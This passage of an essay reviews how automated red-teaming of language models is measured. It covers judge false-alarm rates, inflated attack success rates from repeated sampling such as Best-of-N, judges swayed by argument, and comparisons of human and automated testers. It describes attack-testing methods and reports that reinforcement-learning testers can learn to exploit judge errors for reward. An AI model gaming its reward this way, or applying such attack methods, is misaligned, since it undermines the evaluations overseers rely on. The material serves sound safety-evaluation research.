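The expected measured rate would not fall below 2.7%, however safe the model became. A developer who reduced true failures tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, would see the measured rate fall only from 3.5% to 2.8% and might think the work had achieved little. Anthropic measured rates of around 1% for several Claude models. To measure rates that low informatively, a judge needs a false-alarm rate far below 2.7%.

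### Equal accuracy, different failure rates

A biased judge could still compare two models fairly if its errors affected both equally. But equal accuracy doesn't guarantee this, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If a judge catches a share $s$ of the failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless replies, a true failure rate $\alpha$ produces an expected measured rate of

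$$m = s\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both fail 50% of the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first model's failures and flags 16% of its harmless replies, but catches 90% and flags 30% for the second. They also cite a study where something similar happened in practice. Two judges often mistook one type of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

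Uneven errors can also distort comparisons between a model's replies to two different messages, which researchers use to study pushback. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then sent different follow-up messages. An automatic judge classified each reply by whether it made an unsupported claim. Its overall F1 was 91.6 (out of 100), but it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of acceptable replies, depending on the message.

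According to this judge, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points compared with a neutral follow-up. When another language model labelled the same 300 pairs of replies, the difference was only 2.3 points, small enough that it could be due to chance. The second model can also make mistakes, and the false-alarm rates came from small samples (the highest was 7 of 21 replies). Even so, the effect isn't well established, because it depends so heavily on the choice of judge.

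### One attempt or 392?

Attack success rates may not be comparable even with a perfect judge, because researchers count successes differently. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for GCG against the same model. Its researchers drew 392 replies to each request for their own attack and kept the one scored most harmful, but drew only one reply per request for GCG. Even if each reply had only an independent 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of the 392 would be harmful about 98% of the time.

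Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve by sending Llama 2 7B Chat 160 undisguised requests from another study, 50 times each, with settings that made its replies unusually random. Their judge flagged at least one reply to 83% of the requests. The best of the original study's 17 attack methods had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but anyone who proposes a new attack and allows it 50 attempts should also report the result of sending each plain request 50 times.

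Converting a single-attempt failure rate into a 50-attempt rate requires knowing how the failures are spread across requests. Suppose two models both fail on 20% of single attempts. One always fails on a fifth of the requests and never on the others, so its rate after 50 attempts is still 20%. The other has a 20% chance of failing on every request, so its rate after 50 independent attempts is almost 100%.

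Repeated attempts, like longer conversations, also add false alarms. Refusal matching has a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, so 50 independent attempts would flag about 75% of requests at least once, even if the model never failed.

The requests themselves may be the problem. Some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests were quite innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

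Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a high success rate doesn't make a testing procedure informative, because the rate may be high against safe models too. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failure is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If the attack succeeds against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, the ratio is only 1.5, so a failure is weak evidence of safety.

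When failures are rare, even a test that finds none is weak evidence of their true rate. By Kaur's formula, finding no failures in 520 messages is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. With refusal matching as the judge, a developer would hardly ever see such a result anyway, because 520 harmless replies would produce about 14 false alarms.

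### When the search learns from the judge

A judge's average error rate is a poor guide to its reliability once a search selects for its errors. OpenAI Moderation, for example, sometimes flags refusals that mention bombs. Suppose, using invented figures, that one kind of message draws a truly harmful reply 10% of the time, while another always draws such a refusal, which the judge flags 60% of the time. Training the search on the judge's verdicts would favour the second kind, so the measured failure rate would rise towards 60% while the rate of truly harmful replies fell towards zero.

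Beutel and colleagues trained a plain reinforcement learning tester with a moderation classifier as its only measure of success. The tester's 96% success rate came from the same classifier, so it may include classifier errors that the tester learned to exploit, and it doesn't show how many of the replies were harmful.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of five attacks on four open models, people labelled 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had flagged. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes random changes to the characters in a request and can collect up to 10,000 replies. It doesn't train on the judge's score, but it gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flags that people confirmed. Human ratings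 of harm also didn't rise consistently as the attacks were refined, including for one that used a judge's score directly.

The study's title refers to its finding that four other judges performed close to chance on a difficult set of replies, half harmful and half harmless, all of which one judge had already flagged. Ordinary refusals are much easier to judge, and in Wan and colleagues' comparison all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies. The study's labels also can't show how many failures the first judge missed. Its totals are inconsistent too, since it counts 1,437 of the 6,642 replies as harmful but gives this as 78%, when it is 22%.

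Researchers at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia found false successes while training a tester against a financial assistant's safeguards. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) picked out 274 successes that the judge, Opus 4.8, had explained in a suspicious way. One of the researchers read them all and found that none had achieved the tester's goal. Because the team chose suspicious cases, this doesn't show how common such errors were. They also point out that a judge's mistake doesn't prove the tester learned to exploit it. That would require evidence that the mistake became more frequent with training.

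Another task had a clearer shortcut. The tester had to hide a specified name or phone number from a program that detects personal information. If the tester leaves it out, the detector finds nothing and the attack looks successful. The team's reward therefore gives no credit unless the exact value appears in the message. A simple check like this is hard to fool, but it can reject a valid disguise, such as a name written in unusual characters.

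Capping the reward for a high score also reduces a tester's incentive to exploit the judge. *DiveR-CT* requires the judge's score to reach a threshold instead of maximising it, so scores of 0.83 and 0.96 count the same. Its experiments suggest that greater emphasis on the score increases the risk of exploitation. However, a false alarm that passes the threshold still earns full credit.

### Judges that change their verdict

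Language models can also change their verdicts when someone argues with them. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 14 judging tasks. Each model first gave a verdict, for example on whether a reply was safe. The researchers then repeated the question, made changes that shouldn't matter, or challenged the verdict for up to ten turns.

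Repetition and harmless changes altered 2% to 9% of the judge's verdicts, depending on the model. Scripted challenges altered 25% to 71%, and challenges from another language model that adapted its arguments to the judge's answers altered 62% to 91%. The most effective scripted opening was an invented claim that three independent reviewers had disagreed.

On the tasks with known answers, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted challenges were away from the right answer, as were 70% under the adaptive persuader. Giving in therefore usually made these judges less accurate. The figures don't show that the judges gave in more readily when they were right, because if a judge is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question and changes its answers at random, 60% of the changes will be for the worse.

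The researchers chose borderline cases, which raised the rate of changed verdicts. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, that rate was 5 to 13 percentage points lower for scripted challenges and about the same for the adaptive persuader. They didn't test people under the same pressure, so it is unclear whether human judges would change their verdicts less often.

Most judges in automated tests give a single, unchallenged verdict, so the 2% to 9% range is the most relevant. But even a single verdict can depend on how the reply is worded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 finding that adding an apology to the start of a reply could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. The full problem would apply to a judge that hears appeals or debates its decisions with another model.

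### What it costs to check a judge

Written criteria are the easiest remedy. Wan and colleagues recommend stating whether every reply that complies with a harmful request counts as a failure, or only those that could cause harm. Their own criterion combined the two. For weapons and hacking, a reply that offered steps counted even if the steps wouldn't work, while fake news had to be believable enough to do damage. Publishing the judge's instructions, version and cutoff takes almost no effort and lets other researchers repeat the measurement.

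A sample of human labels costs more, but it lets a developer correct the measured rate. Solving the earlier equation for the true rate gives

$$\alpha = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating $s$ and $f$ from replies that people have labelled. Suppose refusal matching flags 3% of a new model's replies. Using $s = 0.854$ and $f = 0.027$ from Wan and colleagues' sample, the corrected failure rate is $(0.030 - 0.027)/(0.854 - 0.027)$, or about 0.4%.

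That estimate is very uncertain. Even with 992 harmless replies in the sample, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 1.9% to 3.9%, which would put the true failure rate anywhere from zero to about 1.3%. A smaller sample can make the correction useless. Crayton used 48 labelled replies per message to correct an apparent difference of 11.3 percentage points between two of the messages, and got 3.2 points with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

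*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If a judge catches 55% of failures and flags 48% of harmless replies, an error of one point in the measured rate moves the corrected rate by 14 points. In principle, a developer can reuse the labels for another target model if the judge makes the same errors on both, but the Claude 2.1 example is a reason to check that it does. Developers also have reason to check when the tester has trained against the judge, because it may draw out replies unlike those in the original sample.

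Random sampling takes a lot of reading when failures are rare. At a true rate of 1%, people would have to read about 5,000 replies to find 50 failures. Concentrating on replies that several judges classify differently takes less work. In Wan and colleagues' data, the judges disagreed on 112 replies and unanimously flagged another 10. Those 122 replies include at least 45 of the 48 labelled failures, since Llama Guard 3 flagged all but three. In *Jagged Judges*, disagreement among the nine models was the best of three low-effort ways to predict which verdicts would change under pressure.

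Automated judges can agree and still be wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes almost unanimous in a wrong verdict, and each was much less accurate on replies that all the others had misjudged. A developer should therefore also have people read a random sample of the replies that every judge passed.

If a tester learns from one judge, a different one should grade the final attacks. This requires little more than a second automatic reading of each reply. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) describes a tester trained for conversations, with GPT-4o as the separate judge, and compares GPT-4o's scores with human ratings. It reports substantial agreement but still lists exploitation of the reward as a limitation. A second judge can't expose mistakes it shares with the first, and it stops being an independent check if developers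 keep adjusting the tester to improve the second judge's score.

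## Do automated tests beat human testers?

Programs have outperformed people in some studies and done worse in others. Many of these results are hard to interpret because one side made far more attempts, had better access to the target model, or could hold a conversation while the other could send only one message.

### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, people and programs test the same target model with the same access and comparable budgets, and the same judge scores both. Neither side should have used that judge before, since a tester trained on its scores may have learned to exploit its errors. If people do the judging, they shouldn't know whether a person or a program wrote each message.

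Programs and human testers are hard to compare on equal budgets. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that programs often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people, and that the cost per attempt differs greatly. An equal limit on attempts would therefore penalise a program designed to make thousands of cheap ones, but setting no limit would penalise people. Giving each side the same amount of money is closer to the choice a developer faces. The comparison also depends on the testers' skill, and open competitions attract so many beginners that their average entrant does not show how well a good human tester would do.

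The winner can also depend on what the comparison counts. In this example, all the figures are invented, and checking a flagged reply costs 50 cents:

| | People | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost of the attempts | \$1,500 | \$1,000 |
| Flagged replies | 200 | 5,000 |
| Cost of checking them | \$100 | \$2,500 |
| Confirmed failures | 150 (15%) | 2,500 (2.5%) |
| Different kinds of failure | 50 | 70 |
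| Cost per confirmed failure | \$10.67 | \$1.40 |
| Cost per kind of failure | \$32 | \$50 |

Human testers make the model fail in a higher share of attempts, but the program costs much less per failure found. However, most of the failures it finds are variants of one another, so it costs more than human testing for each distinct kind of failure.

Suppose human testers find 50 kinds of failure, a program finds 70, and 30 kinds appear in both sets. A developer who ran both tests would know of 90 kinds, including 20 that only people found and 40 that only the program found. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many kinds both missed. People found 30 of the program's 70 kinds, or 43%. If they found the same share of all the kinds that exist, there are about 117, and about 27 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because failures that are easy for people to find tend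 to be easy for the program too.

### Generated questions and crowdworkers' questions

Perez and colleagues matched some of these conditions. They sent the Gopher chatbot the 2,598 questions that crowdworkers had used to open conversations in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, and 2,598 more from each of their automated methods. The same classifier judged all the replies. None of the main methods beat the crowdworkers on both failure rate and variety, though the reinforcement learning tester with its strongest penalty roughly equalled them.

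The comparison also put the crowdworkers at a disadvantage in two ways. They had written their questions for other chatbots, mostly versions of BlenderBot, while the reinforcement learning tester was trained against Gopher's chatbot. And the comparison used only their opening questions, although they had seven turns each and did better in the later ones. The result is harder to interpret because the judge was trained on the crowdworkers' conversations and then supplied the reward for the tester.

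Perez and colleagues also found that 36% of the crowdworkers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% to about 19% of the generated ones. They conclude that people and programs complement each other because they find different failures. But the crowdworkers were instructed to provoke an unsafe reply, while the simplest automated method only asked Gopher for questions to ask someone. A smaller tester, described earlier, reached the same 36% when its examples strongly favoured successful questions. The gap may therefore come more from the instructions and examples than from any lasting difference between people and programs.

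The best-known evidence for automated testing is that it found failures people missed. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 noun phrases in the chatbot's replies most closely associated with offensiveness, and 37 of them never appear in the crowdworkers' dataset. They made a similar list from the generated questions, and 35 of those 100 phrases never appear in the crowdworkers' own messages.

A phrase's absence from the human dataset doesn't necessarily mean that the human testers missed that kind of failure, because a chatbot can insult someone in many different words. Gopher's chatbot may also favour phrases that BlenderBot seldom uses, whoever is testing it, though this objection doesn't apply to the list from the questions. In addition, the program generated half a million questions, while the human dataset has about 79,000 utterances. A phrase that occurs once in 50,000 utterances would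 probably appear several times in the larger collection, but it would be missing from the smaller one about a fifth of the time by chance.

The phrase count also doesn't show how many of the failures that crowdworkers found were missing from the program's results. To find out, researchers would need to have people and a program test the same chatbot, then sort both sets of failures by type.

### Are the automated failures more systematic?

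Yu and Sagae make the stronger claim that their method exposes more systematic problems than crowdworkers do. As part of their evidence, they compare crowdworkers, whose safe messages drew offensive replies 12.9% of the time, with their own best automated tester. That tester drew unsafe replies 26.32% of the time, although only 17.11% of its messages were unsafe.

These figures don't measure the same thing, because the 26.32% covers replies to all messages, including unsafe ones. The comparable figure would be the share of the tester's safe messages that drew unsafe replies. Yu and Sagae don't give it, but their totals set limits on it. As calculated earlier, the sample of about 152 examples included 40 unsafe replies and 26 unsafe messages, so at least 14 of the unsafe replies followed safe messages. At most, all 40 did. With 126 safe messages, the share therefore lies between

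$$\frac{40-26}{126} \approx 11\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{40}{126} \approx 32\%$$

The crowdworkers' 12.9% falls within this range, so the tester's polite messages may have been anywhere from slightly less effective than theirs to more than twice as effective. A table showing how many safe and unsafe messages drew each kind of reply would narrow the range.

Even with that table, the comparison wouldn't be fair. The crowdworkers' figure covers several chatbots, while Yu and Sagae tested only BlenderBot. Their automated tester continued conversations in which crowdworkers had already been trying to provoke a bot, so those workers contributed to its successes. It also used BlenderBot's internal states, while the crowdworkers could see only the replies.

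The totals do support the narrower claim that, in this sample, at least as high a proportion of the trained tester's safe messages drew unsafe replies as of BlenderBot's without training. BlenderBot's messages included 127 safe ones and drew 14 unsafe replies in total. Even if all 14 followed safe messages, the rate would be 11.0%, while the trained tester's was at least 11.1%.

Yu and Sagae compared the style of generated and human messages used to test for contradictions. None of 100 generated messages asked a repetitive question about something the chatbot had already said, compared with 15% of the human messages they examined. Only 39% of the generated messages contained questions, compared with 53% of the human ones. But untrained BlenderBot asked questions in 43% of its messages, so most of that difference existed before training.

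A test can also avoid obvious tricks without finding a systematic problem. The same kind of message should cause such a problem in many conversations. Yu and Sagae suggest some kinds of message that might do this, such as those that begin with "They should" or "You are not". To support their claim, they would need to try these openings in new conversations and compare the results with those of the crowdworkers' favourite tricks.

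### Two thousand attempts or eight?

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) uses much more data, covering 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. The data come from Crucible, a website where visitors try to break language models by hand or with their own programs. A typical challenge is to make a chatbot reveal a secret it has been told to protect. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues work at Dreadnode, the security company that runs Crucible.

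Users who worked only by hand eventually solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried, compared with 69.5% where users used some automation. The site checks solutions itself, so false alarms from a judge can't explain the gap.

Automated sessions might succeed more often because they make more attempts. They averaged about 472 attempts, while manual sessions averaged eight. If every attempt had the site's average 2% chance of success, a session of eight independent attempts would succeed at least once about 15% of the time, and a session of 472 almost always would. Some users automated far more attempts than that, and the most active user on the site made 37,698.

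The method for classifying sessions makes this problem worse. The researchers first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and language models to sort the less obvious cases. So someone who gave up after three messages counts as a manual tester, and a persistent person who types quickly could be counted as a program.

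Users also chose whether to automate. Those who did could write code and cared enough to do so, and they might have done better than average by hand too. Differences in difficulty are less of a concern, because Mulla and colleagues also give results for each challenge. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30, though on some of these only one or two people used it.

Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. The researchers describe the manual attempts as 5.2 times as fast, but the two medians imply nearly eight times. They acknowledge that the difference is partly a selection effect, since people don't write programs for challenges they can solve in two minutes.

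The tasks may also suit programs unusually well. A secret has either come out or not, so a program can try hundreds of variations and stop as soon as one works. Feedback would be much less reliable in a test for subtly bad medical advice.

### Experts, competition entries and a government pilot

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues found that experienced human testers got past models' safeguards more often than six automated methods combined.

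Up to three people tried each request, and each could hold a conversation for up to 30 minutes, while the programs had to succeed with a single message. About 92% of the human successes took more than one turn, so the study may have measured the advantage of conversations as much as the advantage of people. However, two of the programs had white-box access and the people didn't. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two sides. Automated testers can now hold conversations too, so the result is a poor guide to how people and programs would compare in 2026.

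In a newer comparison, Wallace and colleagues found that OpenAI's trained automated tester succeeded more often than human entries from a 2025 public competition. They used the competition's scenarios, which involved instructions planted in material that a model reads. The tester's advantage depended partly on access to the target. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human entries when it had to submit a single attack without trying it first, and considerably better when it could practise on the target.

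Wallace and colleagues note that the result doesn't mean their tester is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not produce. The experiment couldn't measure this ability because the competition had already fixed the scenarios and goals.

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot by the US standards agency in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The agency tested them with fixed messages, with people trying to make them fail, and with people using them normally. The example scores that NIST (2025) published for three applications run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. These are based on annotators' labels:

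| Application | Fixed messages | People trying to cause failures | People using it normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
| TV guide that should avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

The fixed messages gave the lowest score for two applications and the highest for the third. A developer who used only those messages would have thought the travel planner much less risky than the human testers' conversations suggested.

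However, the pilot used only five fixed messages for the travel planner, three for the TV guide and eight for the meal planner, so one bad answer could change a score considerably. Several of the meal messages concerned dietary restrictions, which may have made mistakes more likely. The scores cover both how useful the replies were and whether they broke a rule. Since the fixed messages didn't adapt to the replies, the pilot didn't test automated search.

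### What people contribute

People decide what a test should look for. Perez and colleagues' automated test checked replies for phone numbers only after the researchers had thought of that harm. A language model can also suggest harms to test for, but someone still has to decide which ones matter.

To allow for unexpected harms, NIST used a questionnaire after each test to ask the people who had tried to break an application whether it had also produced harmful output outside the assigned task. An automated judge that checks only for spoilers would miss such output, even if the test included the message that triggered it.

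People also know things about their own communities and professions that a model may get wrong. *PersonaTeaming* tested whether a program could imitate different perspectives by having it write as an invented character. Automatically generated characters who were expert attackers raised the average success rate against six models from 15.3% to 22.3%. Two hand-written characters based on ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, lowered it slightly.

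The researchers found some of the generated characters stereotypical. A practitioner who used the system said that most of its messages sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member speaking. Such messages can still expose a fault, but they may miss the slang, worries and assumptions of the group's members.

People also judge how serious a reply is, sometimes with expert knowledge that crowdworkers lack. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that red teaming has no standard definition of success, and argues that automation should support human judgement instead of replacing it. People find these decisions hard too. NIST's annotators, asked whether a reply broke an application's rules, answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 cases before the agency calibrated their labels.

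### What programs contribute

Programs are most useful for measuring small changes and repeating a test on every new model. To detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% between versions, a developer would need about 4,700 messages per model, even with a perfect judge and independent messages. That number gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. At Ganguli and colleagues' cost of about \$1.50 per attempt, crowdworkers' pay alone would be about \$7,000 per model. A program can make that many attempts overnight and repeat them for the next version.

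A developer could save money by reusing old human messages, but they become less useful as models improve. When Wallace and colleagues reran the human competition entries on GPT-5.6, none of them worked. A new automated search in the same scenarios still succeeded occasionally, in fewer than 4% of attempts. With the old entries alone, the problem would have seemed solved. The automated tester was also used in training GPT-5.6, so a person or another program unfamiliar to the model might have found more failures.

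### Combining the two

*PersonaTeaming* also studied people and programs working together. Eleven industry testers of generative AI first rewrote messages by hand, then used a tool with fixed categories of harm and attack. Finally, they invented characters, had a model rewrite messages in character, and edited the results.

Participants who made more edits to the model's messages caused more failures (correlation 0.79), while those who invented more characters caused fewer (−0.68). One person invented four characters, made nine edits and caused four failures. The participant who invented the most characters made three edits and caused none. The researchers suggest that polishing messages is a better use of time than inventing more characters.

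The correlations are weak evidence for this advice, though it is plausible. Each edit was another attempt, so people who made more edits had more chances to succeed. All participants took a similar number of actions, between 15 and 21, so time spent on characters left less for attempts. There were also only 11 participants, and the 95% interval for the first correlation is wide, from 0.35 to 0.94.

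The study can't show whether the combination beats people working alone either. Everyone used the methods in the same order, with the combination last, so they had already practised when they reached it. They also spent about 30 minutes on it, compared with 10 on each of the others.

All of the participants were surprised by messages based on their own characters and said they wouldn't have thought of them. Several used the model's suggestions to change approach when their attacks became repetitive, often without following the suggestions closely. Participants saw the tool as a cheaper option when no human testers were available, but didn't want it to replace them.

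Participants who based their characters on themselves held back from very harmful messages, while those who invented someone else were more willing to continue. Writing as someone else might make the work less upsetting and help testers cover subjects they would otherwise avoid, but their messages may be less like what a real user would send.

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people supply the ideas and programs try out the variations. In their data, users who combined manual and automated sessions on a challenge solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual work alone and 76.9% for automation alone. The combined group's lower success rate than automation alone doesn't necessarily count against the recommendation. Many people probably wrote a program only after failing by hand, so the combined group may have had more than its share of difficult challenges. An experiment that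 randomly assigned testers to the three approaches, with equal time for each, would avoid this problem.
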